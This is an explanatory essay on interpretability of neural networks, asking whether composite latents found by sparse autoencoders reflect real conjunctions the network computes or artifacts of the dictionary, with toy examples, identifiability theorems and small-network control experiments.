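# Telling a real conjunction in a neural network from an artifact of a sparse dictionary

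## What a composite latent is, and four things it could reflect

One of the most common tools in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network, is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second, much simpler network that rewrites the first network's internal activity as a short list of active units, which researchers call latents. Many latents fire on inputs that people can describe in a few words. Some fire only when two properties occur together, for example on blue squares but not on blue circles or red squares. Such a composite latent might mean that the network has combined the two properties into something it later uses. It might also be a compact way for the SAE to record two properties that the network represents separately. The latent can look the same in both cases.

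### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer turns the input into a list of numbers, called the activation, which one can treat as a vector with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The individual numbers, or neurons, are often hard to interpret on their own. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

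*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defines a linear representation as one in which each feature has its own direction in activation space. An input with several features is represented by the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present. Word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in a language model, are the usual illustration: "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions but for many more that are nearly perpendicular, and the small networks trained for the paper learned to use these. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions is said to use superposition. This causes interference, because reading off one direction also picks up a little of its neighbours. Interference stays low when features are sparse, meaning that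 few of them are present on any one input. A recent survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), applies the term only when the directions overlap and a single decoder of a given type can recover each feature to within a stated tolerance.

The word "feature" has no agreed definition. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions without committing to any. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, find it most helpful to think of a feature as a unit of data that is useful for future computations. This report uses the word in a similar sense, to mean a property of the input that the network itself represents and uses.

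If activations are sums of a few directions from a long list, one can try to recover the list. An SAE does this in two steps. The encoder turns an activation h into a much longer vector f, and the decoder turns f back into an approximation of h:

f = ReLU(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most entries of f can be exactly zero. Each entry of f is one latent. The matching column of W_dec is that latent's decoder vector, the direction it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

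loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·S(f)

The first term measures the reconstruction error. S(f) penalises activity in the latents, often by adding up their values, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the error. (Some designs cap the number of active latents instead.) Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of this kind on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents.

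This loss doesn't measure what the network does with h afterwards. Bricken and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the downstream effects can then be used to check the result. But it also means that an SAE can reach a low loss with latents that match no feature of the network. Bricken and colleagues still call the units "features", but the term "latent" is more neutral because it leaves open whether they match any.

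### Why one latent can be cheaper than two

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary could have six latents, one per colour and one per shape, so that a blue square activates two of them, or nine latents, one per combination, so that a blue square activates only one. Both dictionaries can reconstruct the activations perfectly. Suppose that decoder vectors have length 1 and that the blue and square directions are perpendicular. Separate "blue" and "square" latents, each at strength 1, then add 2 to the sparsity penalty. A single "blue square" latent, pointing halfway between the two directions, needs strength √2 and adds about 1.41. The loss doesn't penalise the dictionary's three extra latents, so the composite dictionary has the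 lower loss even though, by assumption, the network has no separate representation of a blue square.

It is less clear how common the combination has to be. Leask and colleagues say that the incentive exists even for independent features, while Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe it for factors that frequently occur together. These claims are compatible, because even independent factors often occur together when each has only a few values. With three colours and three shapes, all equally common and independent, each pair appears in one input out of nine. With a thousand of each, there would be a million pairs, far more than most dictionaries could hold, so probably only the common pairs would get a latent.

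Some latents in dictionaries trained on language models look composite. Wattenberg and Viégas noticed that the catalogue Bricken and colleagues published has one latent for prepositions in scientific and statistical text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but none for English prepositions in general. Perhaps the small language model represents the two kinds of preposition as different features. Or perhaps it has separate features for "preposition" and "text about poetry", and the SAE combined them in one latent because that lowered its training loss.

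### The joint component

To say precisely what is at issue, take two properties that are each either present or absent. Let a be 1 when the input is blue and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 when it is a square and 0 otherwise. The activation is then

h = h₀ + a·u + b·v + ab·w

Here h₀ is the activation when neither property is present, u is what blue adds by itself, and v is what square adds by itself. The product ab equals 1 only when both are present, so w is whatever a blue square's activation contains beyond the sum of the two separate contributions. This is the joint component. One can solve for it from the four possible inputs:

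w = h(blue square) − h(blue only) − h(square only) + h(neither)

Inputs to a real network also vary in many other properties, so each of these four terms must be an average over inputs, or the four inputs must match in everything but colour and shape.

The formula assumes no theory of how networks represent things. It has four vectors on each side, so any activations will fit it. Measured values of w are never exactly zero, so the empirical question is whether w is large enough to matter.

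A representation can still be linear when w is nonzero, because we can always count "both present" as a third feature with w as its direction. The activation is then a plain sum again. Elhage and colleagues make the more general point that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

w doesn't have to be a new direction either. Suppose blue adds (1, 0), square adds (0, 1), and the layer then rescales every nonzero activation to length 1, roughly as the normalisation steps in many networks do. A blue square comes out as (0.71, 0.71) instead of (1, 1), so w is (−0.29, −0.29). This joint component only weakens the blue and square parts, and no part of the network has computed that the input is a blue square.

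### Four cases

The four cases depend on whether w exists and on the readers. A reader is a later neuron, attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in a text) or output whose response depends on a given direction. An activation h with three coordinates, h₁, h₂ and h₃, is enough to show all four cases. Let h₀ be (0, 0, 0), u be (1, 0, 0) and v be (0, 1, 0). Where there is a joint component, let it be (0, 0, 1).

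| Case | Activation for a blue square | Later neurons | Response to neither / blue only / square only / both | Response to both once w is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Parts read separately | (1, 1, 0) | ReLU(h₁) | 0 / 1 / 0 / 1 | no w to remove |
| | | ReLU(h₂) | 0 / 0 / 1 / 1 | no w to remove |
| 2. Conjunction computed later | (1, 1, 0) | ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1) | 0 / 0 / 0 / 1 | no w to remove |
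| 3. Joint component without a reader | (1, 1, 1) | ReLU(h₁) | 0 / 1 / 0 / 1 | 1 |
| | | ReLU(h₂) | 0 / 0 / 1 / 1 | 1 |
| 4. Joint component with a reader | (1, 1, 1) | ReLU(h₃) | 0 / 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 |

In case 1, the network stores the parts and uses each one separately. The neuron that reads h₁ responds the same way to a blue square as to anything else that is blue. An SAE may still learn a latent with decoder vector (0.71, 0.71, 0) that fires only on blue squares. This latent is a dictionary artifact, even though it reconstructs blue squares perfectly.

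Case 2 has the same activations but a different next layer, which contains the neuron ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1). This neuron outputs 0 for blue alone or square alone, and 1 for the two together. So the network does compute "blue square", but only after the layer the SAE was trained on, and at that layer the composite latent is still an artifact. It is easy to mistake the latent for a real conjunction because the network's behaviour does depend on the combination. An SAE trained on the next layer's output could have a "blue square" latent that reflects a real conjunction.

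The activations split neatly into a colour part and a shape part in both cases, so observing this split does not rule out case 2. A reply in the comments on Apollo Research's post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* makes the point that compositional structure in the activations does not establish that the model uses it.

In case 3 a joint component is present, but every later weight on h₃ is zero, so subtracting w would not change any response. A component like this could easily arise as a by-product, since the earlier layers contain many nonlinear neurons that mix their inputs. For example, Wattenberg and Viégas cite work suggesting that networks compute the exclusive-or of pairs of features, which is true when exactly one of the two is present. The exclusive-or equals a + b − 2ab, so any direction x that carries it adds −2x to w, whether or not a later layer uses it. A composite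 latent that follows w in case 3 tracks something that is really in the activation, so it is incidental rather than an artifact of the SAE. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which help explain the activations' statistical structure, from features of the model, which the model's own computations use. The joint component in case 3 is a feature of the activations only.

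Case 4 is the genuine conjunction. A later neuron that reads h₃ responds only to blue squares, and removing w reduces its response to zero. This is the only case where the composite latent corresponds to something the network has computed by this layer and then uses.

The table also shows why no single kind of observation is enough. Cases 1 and 2 have the same activations, as do cases 3 and 4, while cases 2 and 4 have the same responses. Finding both a joint component and behaviour that depends on the combination still doesn't establish case 4. Suppose a blue square produces (1, 1, 1) and the later neuron computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), ignoring h₃. Both checks come out positive, but the response stays at 1 after w is removed. Establishing case 4 therefore requires showing that the response depends on w. In a large network, some later components may use w while others rebuild the conjunction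 from u and v, in which case a latent will fit case 4 only to a degree.

"This model has a concept of a blue square" is a claim about what the network represents, and in cases 1 and 2 it is false of the layer in question, however well the description fits the inputs that activate the latent. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale that runs from presence in the activations to an explanation of the computation, and they stress that a feature people can describe well need not be one the network uses. Mistaking a composite latent for a single concept can also make interventions have unintended effects. Suppose a researcher deletes the composite latent in case 1 to remove one concept. The activation for a blue square goes from (1, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 0), which removes both blue and square, while the activations for blue circles and red squares don't change. Using the dictionary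 as an inventory of what the network can represent would also be a mistake, because a network with separate colours and shapes can represent a blue hexagon as blue plus hexagon, even if that pair was too rare for the dictionary to include.

### Where the question comes from

The example of colours and shapes comes from a 1989 paper by the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) uses it to compare ways in which neurons might encode objects. One scheme has a neuron for every pair of colour and shape. Another has separate neurons for colours and for shapes, and represents an object by activating one of each. Olah remarks that a linear probe (a linear classifier trained to predict a property from activations) would find "red" under the first scheme, although he would not say that the scheme has a "red" feature. Composite latents raise the reverse problem, because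 the dictionary has latents for pairs when the network may represent only the separate colours and shapes.

Olah also gives a reason a network might represent pairs. Suppose a later neuron should fire for black circles and white triangles, but not for black triangles or white circles. It will fail if it can only add a score for colour to a score for shape. The two wanted objects have the same combined score as the two unwanted ones, because each colour and each shape is counted once in both totals, so the neuron cannot rank both wanted objects above both unwanted ones. A neuron for each colour-shape pair makes the task trivial. Detecting "blue and square" does not need such neurons, since a threshold on the sum is enough, as in case 2. So whether a network needs a joint component depends on what its later layers compute.

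The worry about SAEs specifically developed in 2024. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders et al., 2024) credits Demian Till with the argument that the sparsity penalty favours common combinations, and tests it on data modelled on Olah's coloured shapes. In Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Olah separated two ideas that the definition of a linear representation had combined. One is that every feature is a single direction, and the other, which he considers much deeper, is that features combine by addition and grow in intensity by scaling. For two given parts, w measures how far addition fails, unless we count the pair as a separate feature.

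Wattenberg and Viégas's survey, published the same month, starts with a limit of addition. If a scene with a duck and a capybara is represented as the duck vector plus the capybara vector, the sum doesn't record which animal is sitting on the other. They review several remedies. One multiplies the second vector by a fixed matrix before adding it. This marks its role without creating a joint component, though a dictionary would then list each concept twice, once for each role. Another multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other and compresses the result back to the original size. For m features this yields up to m² combined vectors, one for each ordered pair, and in the formula above the whole representation would be in w, with nothing in u or v. Wattenberg and Viégas call their arguments conjectural and report mixed evidence that trained networks use products of this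 kind. They also suggest that a principled way of factoring latents like the preposition ones could recover the primitive features and shorten the catalogue. Factoring would be right in cases 1 and 2, but for a genuine conjunction it would discard w, the part that later layers read.

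## Why the activations of one layer leave the question open

Whether to factor a composite latent depends partly on what later layers read, but SAE training uses no information about those layers. In its January 2025 post, Apollo Research argues that the same problem affects any method that breaks up one layer's activations in isolation. Such methods include principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most.

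The post gives a rough criterion for each of the two kinds of feature. Features of the activations are those that give the shortest description of the activations. Features of the model are those that make the causal graph of the whole network as simple as possible, with one node per feature and few connections between nodes. The two sets could be the same, but nothing in SAE training makes them so.

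### Structure that later layers ignore

Some structure in the activations comes from the data. Suppose a network takes two numbers, x and y, that always fall on a complicated curve, but the network treats them as unrelated. Its activations will still trace out the curve. A researcher could find the curve and describe it in detail, even though no computation in the network depends on it.

Other structure in the activations is a by-product of the network's computation. Apollo Research imagines a layer of ten neurons that receives a number x, followed by an output that approximates x² with a fixed weighted sum of the ten activations. The output depends on only one direction in activation space, given by the output weights, and nothing about the activations marks that direction as special. One reader of the post ran PCA on the activations and found that the second component came fairly close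 to x², though it wasn't much help in understanding the network. Another pointed out that PCA does find the right direction when applied to gradients, which measure how much the output changes when each activation changes. This works because every gradient in the example is a multiple of the output weights, but it uses information about the next layer.

The ten-neuron case looks easy because one can inspect the output weights. In a larger version, 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions and each function uses ten neurons, so the ten-dimensional spaces have to overlap. Each space may contain only one direction that affects later computation. The other directions would still respond to inputs from a recognisable subtask, so latents that follow them could look quite interpretable. This is one way to get case 3, a joint component that later computation doesn't use.

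### Two networks with the same activations

We can make the argument exact by extending cases 1 and 2 to two small networks that share every weight up to some layer. The activation at that layer has four coordinates, h₁ to h₄, which stand for blue, red, square and circle. Each network has four neurons in the next layer. In network A, each neuron takes one coordinate as input: ReLU(h₁), ReLU(h₂), ReLU(h₃) and ReLU(h₄). In network B, each neuron combines a colour coordinate with a shape coordinate: ReLU(h₁ + h₃ − 1), ReLU(h₁ + h₄ − 1), ReLU(h₂ + h₃ − 1) and ReLU(h₂ + h₄ − 1).

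| Input | Activation in both networks | Next layer of A | Next layer of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Blue circle | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Red square | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Red circle | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

Network A uses colour and shape separately, while network B has one neuron for each combination. Any method that uses only the shared layer receives identical data from both, so it must give the same answer for both (or the same spread of answers, if it involves chance). More data or a better loss function won't change this. Labels won't either, since both networks also receive the same inputs.

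The activations of one layer can still settle part of the question. Comparing the average activations for the four kinds of object would show that the joint component w is zero here, and that it is nonzero if we add a fifth coordinate that is 1 only for blue squares. As with cases 3 and 4, the comparison wouldn't show whether a later neuron reads that coordinate.

The construction assumes that A and B share their earlier weights. Training adjusts all the layers together, so a network that needs the combinations might well have different activations from one that doesn't. A commenter on Apollo Research's post made the related point that activations are a good place to start looking, because the network itself constructs them and they contain everything it needs for its prediction. That seems right, and it is consistent with the two-network argument, which rules out proof from one layer's activations.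 They may still be evidence about use. The x² example suggests some caution even about treating them as evidence, because a layer can do exactly what training requires and still vary in directions that don't affect the output.

### Sparsity can favour either dictionary

Some readers took the post to imply that SAEs always learn composites, and one objected that SAEs sometimes find groups of latents that combine. Apollo Research replied that it had made no such claim and gave a counterexample.

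Take two factors with N elements each, and suppose that k elements of each factor are present at a time, as in a picture with several colours and several shapes. A composed dictionary, with one latent per pair, and a factored one, with one latent per element, then compare as follows:

| | Latents in the dictionary | Active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Composed | N² | k² |
| Factored | 2N | 2k |

The composed dictionary has fewer active latents than the factored one when k is 1, the same number when k is 2, and more when k is 3 or higher. With N = 9 and k = 3, the composed dictionary has 81 latents, nine of them active, and the factored one has 18, six of them active. A well-tuned SAE should learn the factored dictionary here. But the network might still use the 81 combinations, perhaps because they suit the later computation better, so we can't tell from sparsity which form it uses.

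This comparison counts active latents, but the result changes if the loss adds up their strengths, as it does in many SAEs. Suppose the colour and shape directions are all perpendicular and each property present has strength 1. The factored code has six latents at strength 1, for a total of 6. The composed code can rebuild the same activation from nine latents at strength √2/3 each, for a total of about 4.2. Under this penalty the composites have the lower total for every k, although they need a much larger dictionary. Which dictionary gives the lowest loss therefore depends on how many properties occur together, the size of the dictionary and the type of penalty. The later layers don't affect the loss, so an SAE trained on network A would come out the same as one trained on network B.

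### Is the distinction worth making?

One commenter doubted that it is necessary to look at later layers when activations divide neatly into a colour part and a shape part. Perhaps sensible assumptions, such as sparsity and a preference for splitting a space whenever possible, recover most of a network's features, and only unusual cases require looking at later layers. Apollo answered, as with case 2, that a visible split doesn't show that the network uses it. But the team agreed that it had no conclusive argument, which is why it wrote in the title only that this kind of interpretability "may be" doomed. The examples in the post don't show how often the unusual cases occur in real networks, which is an empirical question.

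Another commenter thought the distinction mattered less than the post implied. They argued that one can find how "red" affects later layers by adding up the effects of "red square" and "red circle", since everything red in the example is one or the other. They saw interpretability as translating the network's own language, so they thought it was valuable to know that a layer represents "red" and "square" in some form. Apollo replied that one could defend the network's raw neurons in the same way, since they represent the activations without error. Every feature is some linear combination of neurons, and the job of a decomposition is to find the right combinations. The commenter answered that people can understand a "red square" latent but usually can't understand a neuron.

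The commenter has a good case if the aim is to learn what information a layer holds. Adding up effects also works in network A, as long as the dictionary has a latent for every kind of red thing. It fails when some pairs are too rare to have a latent. It also can't show whether a network has formed a conjunction, because a composed dictionary contains a "red square" latent either way.

Apollo Research suggests that the missing information could come from the activations or gradients of several layers at once, or from the network's weights. A comment on the post adds that weights alone aren't enough either, because two classifiers with identical weights could be sorting different things. One also has to know what the inputs are.

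### The case for unique atoms

Much of this would matter less if activations allowed only one reasonable dictionary. A dictionary is called identifiable if the data determine it uniquely. For SAEs, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines identifiability as agreement between training runs. With unlimited data, independent runs should give nearly the same dictionary, apart from the order and sign of the latents. The paper treats this agreement as a prerequisite for finding a network's true features, since runs that disagree can't all be right.

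The strongest result in favour of uniqueness comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They start from a postulate about the activation f(x) that a network produces for an input x:

f(x) = A·z(x)

The M columns of A are directions of length 1, which they call atomic directions. The vector z(x) lists how strongly each atom is present. Its entries are never negative, and at most K of them are nonzero for any input. The directions must also be well separated in a particular sense. For some fixed γ > 0 and every vector v with at most 2K nonzero entries,

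‖A·v‖ ≥ γ·‖v‖

This is called a lower restricted isometry property. It guarantees that two different codes never produce the same activation. If they did, A would map their difference, a nonzero vector with at most 2K nonzero entries, to zero, which contradicts the inequality.

Now take a competing dictionary with m directions and at most k active at a time, which meets the same separation requirement and reproduces every activation exactly. Peng and colleagues call it efficient if at least one of these holds:

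- it has the same size and the same maximum number of active directions (m = M and k = K);
- it needs fewer active directions (k < K);
- it has fewer directions in total and needs less than twice as many active ones (m < M and k < 2K).

By Theorem 1, if z is "K-rich", any efficient dictionary is the atomic one with its entries reordered. No exact dictionary can describe the activations with fewer active directions than the atomic one, and any smaller exact dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many.

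Richness means that every set of K atoms occurs without any others, at strengths varied enough that the resulting codes don't fit into finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces. If K is 2, blue and square must occur together at many different ratios. Having both always at strength 1 isn't enough, because all such codes lie on a single line.

The proof uses this variety. The activations built from any K atoms fill a K-dimensional space too fully for the competing dictionary to cover them with lower-dimensional subspaces. Some set of k competing directions must therefore span the whole space, so k is at least K. If the two dictionaries have the same size and k = K, every set of K atoms spans the same space as some set of K competing directions. When two sets of atoms share just one atom, their spaces meet only in the line along that atom, and the competing dictionary must have a direction along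 that line. If the competing dictionary is smaller, the proof links each atom to the competing directions needed to rebuild it. When k is below 2K, a counting argument then pairs every atom with a different competing direction, which contradicts the assumption that the competing dictionary is smaller.

Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk through the window every day. The word "sidewalktree" would save space in this person's vocabulary and shorten descriptions. But describing a tree alone would then take two words, "nosidewalk" and "sidewalktree". The vocabulary is now as large as one with "tree" and "sidewalk", and some of its descriptions are longer.

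This is a good reason to doubt that sparse dictionaries always drift towards composites, because composites stop being efficient when parts occur in many combinations and at many strengths. Peng and colleagues also prove that smaller, approximate dictionaries recover the most common atoms. They report evidence for their predictions in two text-embedding models but leave hidden layers for later work.

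### What the conditions leave out

The four coloured shapes don't meet the conditions of Theorem 1. Each object has exactly one colour, so blue and red never occur together, and each property has a fixed strength. A dictionary with one latent per combination can describe every object with a single active latent without contradicting the theorem.

When k is 2 or more, the separation requirement also rules out a dictionary that contains "blue", "square" and a "blue square" direction exactly halfway between them, because some combination of these three vectors is zero. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a comparison between the atoms and a dictionary that has both the parts and their composite. SAE training doesn't impose this requirement, so real dictionaries could contain all three.

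Parts that always occur together are a problem for any theory of this kind, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. If everything blue is square and everything square is blue, always at the same relative strength, then the activations contain only the sum of the two contributions. Infinitely many pairs of vectors have this sum, and all fit the data equally well. If the relative strength varies, the activations span a plane, but they may not determine which two directions in it belong to the parts. In the earlier formula, such data determine only u + v + w. Without blue things that aren't square and square things that aren't blue, the activations can't show whether there is a joint component. For their result on approximate dictionaries, Peng and colleagues therefore assume that each atom is sometimes present without any given other atom.

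A real conjunction breaks the richness condition in a different way. Suppose the network has atoms for blue and square, and a joint atom with direction w for the joint component. The joint atom is present only when blue and square both are. But richness requires every set of K atoms to occur without the rest, including sets that contain the joint atom but not blue. So Theorem 1 can't apply to a network that keeps the two parts and adds a joint component, as in cases 3 and 4.

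Another theorem by Peng and colleagues covers features that depend on each other, though only for a parent feature with two children that exclude each other, such as "pet" with "dog" and "cat". A blue square would instead be a child with two parents. Even in the simpler setting, what the theorem guarantees is when each feature is active, and not its direction. Applied to the formula for blue squares (with h₀ = 0), the reason is that for any λ ≥ 0,

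a·u + b·v + ab·w = (a + λab)·u + b·v + ab·(w − λu)

Both sides give the same activation, and the three terms are active on the same inputs. But the joint direction is w on one side and w − λu on the other. So even when the activations show that something fires exactly for blue squares, they don't determine which direction it adds.

Other theories reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, assumes nothing about how the data arose and derives what any optimal dictionary must look like when the penalty is the sum of latent strengths. Sparse, independent features are stable, but no latent in an optimal dictionary fires only when some other latent fires. So a dictionary with a "blue square" latent can't also have a "blue" latent that fires on everything blue, even if the network has a real conjunction.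 The "blue" latent must be silent on at least some blue squares, whether the "blue square" latent reflects a real conjunction or is an artifact of the dictionary. Dorrell also shows that, under this penalty, an unrealistically wide dictionary gives each direction that occurs in the data its own latent, so splitting doesn't stop at any set of atoms.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from another picture, in which "blue" is a combination of "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle". It shows that SAEs can fully recover features that are extremely sparse and don't overlap. On those assumptions, the specific combinations are easiest to recover, which may partly explain why SAEs lose the general feature. The atoms that a uniqueness theorem identifies depend on its assumptions, so one needs independent reasons to think that a given layer fits one set of assumptions better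 than another.

### Does a unique dictionary show what later layers read?

Suppose the conditions of Theorem 1 do hold. Let networks A and B receive inputs in which colours and shapes occur in every combination of K and at many strengths, and let their shared layer store each property along its own well-separated direction. The efficient dictionary is then unique and lists the separate colours and shapes. It is the same for both networks, even though network B has neurons that respond to combinations. The theorem would correctly show that a "blue square" latent at this layer is an artifact. It wouldn't show whether the network later computes "blue square", because the postulate describes only how inputs become activations.

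The background theory addresses only what a later layer could read. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng) distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility, which means that a linear function can recover each feature. It proves that accessibility is more demanding. When k of m features are present at a time, a number of neurons proportional to k²·log m is enough for both, whereas nonlinear decoding needs only about k·log(m/k). But in the shared layer of A and B, every colour is linearly accessible, and so are many other properties of the input that neither network uses. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise notes that a latent can respond to a single property and help reconstruct activations without being a causally meaningful unit.

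Later layers influence earlier ones during training, so a clean set of atoms might exist because it was useful to later layers. This is a reasonable guess about trained networks, but it is not part of any of these theorems. If it is right, a unique dictionary is weak evidence that later layers use its atoms.

### Irreducible features

A different criterion asks whether a piece of the activation can be taken apart at all. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, allow a feature to occupy several dimensions. They call it reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts, a and b, that meet one of two conditions:

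- a and b are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)·p(b);
- the distribution is a mixture, in which b stays at zero on some share of the inputs and only a varies.

Latitude and longitude illustrate the first condition, since they usually occur together but vary independently. The second condition covers parts that never occur together, such as different breeds of dog. A feature that fits neither condition is irreducible. Real data seldom fit exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how reducible a feature is. They compute the smallest mutual information (a measure of statistical dependence) between its two coordinates over all rotations, and the largest share of its points that lies close to a single line. In GPT-2, they scored 1,000 clusters of SAE latents this way. The clusters for weekdays, months and years, which form circles, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

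Colour and shape can be treated the same way if both vary by degree, with objects ranging from red to blue and from round to square. If the two are independent in the data, the pair is reducible, like latitude and longitude. This is true whether the network reads them separately or reads only their combinations.

Whether a pair counts as reducible also depends on the data, even when the network stays the same. Suppose bluer objects tend to be squarer, and the two coordinates follow a correlated normal distribution with equal spread. A 45° rotation makes the coordinates independent, so the pair still counts as reducible. But the new parts are "bluer and squarer" and "bluer and rounder", which are no use to a network that reads colour. If the dependence follows a curve, there may be no rotation that removes it, which would make the pair irreducible.

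"Irreducible" also does not mean "conjunction". In the earlier example, the activations are (1, 0, 0) for blue alone, (0, 1, 0) for square alone and (1, 1, 1) for a blue square. The third coordinate is zero unless both properties are present, so the distribution is a mixture. The definition therefore splits off the joint component as a separate one-dimensional feature, even if a later neuron takes it as input.

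Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical, and their results show why this matters. Two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, correctly answered 31 and 29 of 49 questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. When the researchers changed the position on the weekday circle, the answers changed accordingly. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of the questions correctly, about as many as guessing would give. It may use the circle for something else, but we can't tell what from the circle alone.

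In an appendix, Engels and colleagues consider an alternative definition that involves the later layers. Let M be everything the network does after a given layer, and divide the activation x into two pieces, P₁x and P₂x. The central condition for calling x reducible is that M(P₁x) + M(P₂x) leads to the same answer as M(P₁x + P₂x). They didn't adopt this as their main definition because it requires a specific set of prompts, which would rule out an open-ended search for features. But it does separate networks A and B, because in A the outputs for "blue" and "square" add up to the output for a blue square, while in B each piece alone gives zero everywhere and the two together switch on the "blue square" neuron.

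## Small networks in which the right answer is known

We can tell networks A and B apart because we chose their weights. In a large language model nobody knows the answer in advance, so it is hard to tell whether a test for real conjunctions works. We can check the test on small networks instead. A good test should find no conjunction in a negative control, which is a network that keeps the parts separate, and should find one in a positive control, which is a network that computes the conjunction and uses it. A test that gives the same result on both can't help with a language model.

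### A negative control with coloured shapes

The 2024 experiments on coloured shapes, which set out to check Demian Till's argument about the sparsity penalty, can serve as a negative control. Each input x has four numbers, two for colours and two for shapes. Exactly one colour and one shape are present, with strengths between 0 and 1, and the four combinations are equally common. A small network compresses x into a two-dimensional activation h and then tries to rebuild it:

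h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

After training, the two colours pointed in opposite directions, and so did the two shapes, with the colour line at right angles to the shape line. Because h is a linear function of the input, the joint component w is exactly zero. Each output neuron reads along the direction of one property. This is case 1, so any latent for a colour-shape pair is a dictionary artifact.

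The researchers then trained SAEs on h. When the colour and the shape always had equal strength, only one of five SAEs with the same settings found any of the four original directions. When the two strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned pairs even more cleanly. A few runs found separate colours and shapes, but other runs with the same settings reached a lower loss with pairs. Adding a penalty for similar decoder vectors didn't help.

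The sparsity penalty favours pairs when the strengths are equal, for the same reason as in the earlier blue-square example, and favours them by less when the strengths vary. Suppose the colour has strength a and the shape has strength b, along perpendicular directions of length 1. Latents for the separate properties need a total strength of a + b to rebuild this point. Four latents along the diagonals can rebuild it with √2 times the larger of a and b. If a and b vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, these totals average 1 and about 0.94, so the diagonal dictionary has a slightly lower penalty.

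However, these diagonal latents also fire on some inputs that don't contain their pair. For example, the latent halfway between blue and square fires on a blue circle whenever blue is stronger than circle.

The researchers also tried data in which 75% of inputs had only one property. More SAEs then found the separate properties, but not reliably. The penalty doesn't explain these failures. When an input has only a colour, of strength a, the penalty is a with separate latents and √2·a with diagonal ones, so separate latents should have the lower average penalty once more than about 22% of inputs have a single property. Perhaps training got stuck. Till suggested something similar about the equal-strength data, where many SAEs didn't find even the exact diagonals that minimise the loss.

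### Did the SAEs make a mistake?

One reader objected that the SAEs hadn't failed. The activations lie in a plane, which has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes, and nothing in the SAE's training data identifies the pair the researchers had in mind. Another reader added that the diagonals fit the data better, most clearly when the strengths are equal, since every activation then lies on a diagonal. The lead researcher agreed that the "true" features of the equal-strength data weren't the ones he had intended.

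The objection is weaker when the strengths vary independently. The activations then fill a square evenly, and the colour and shape coordinates are statistically independent. Positions along the two diagonals are dependent, because a point near a corner on one diagonal must be near zero on the other. So the independence criterion of Engels and colleagues favours the original axes, while the sparsity penalty favours the diagonals.

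The objection is right that an SAE can't be expected to find axes that its training data don't favour. But in both versions the output layer determines which axes the network uses, which makes the network useful as a control.

### More features and wider dictionaries

Four properties in two dimensions are an extreme case. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) used a fixed linear map to place 10, 50 or 100 features in 50 dimensions, with directions as close to perpendicular as they could make them. Each feature was present independently with probability 0.2, always at strength 1. The SAEs had 8 to 100 latents.

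For each pair of features, Bolik and colleagues recorded which latents fired when each feature was present alone and which fired when both were present. Recall is the share of latents active for either feature alone that stay active on the pair. Precision is the share of latents active on the pair that also fire for at least one feature alone. A composite latent fires on the pair but for neither feature alone, so it lowers precision.

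Precision and recall were mostly between 0.8 and 1. They were lowest with ten features and narrow SAEs, where recall fell but precision stayed close to 1. Some latents that were active for the parts were inactive for the pair, but few new ones became active. In larger runs, with 500 to 5,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, very narrow SAEs scored poorly, and the scores rose sharply as the number of latents approached the number of features.

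The data probably explain much of the difference from the coloured-shapes results. The main experiments with coloured shapes used only four inputs, all of them pairs. In Bolik and colleagues' data, any two given features occur together on 4% of inputs, and when one is present the other is absent 80% of the time. With 100 features there are also far more pairs than latents, so separate latents for single features are much more useful. Real text probably contains both situations, since some properties nearly always occur together and others combine freely.

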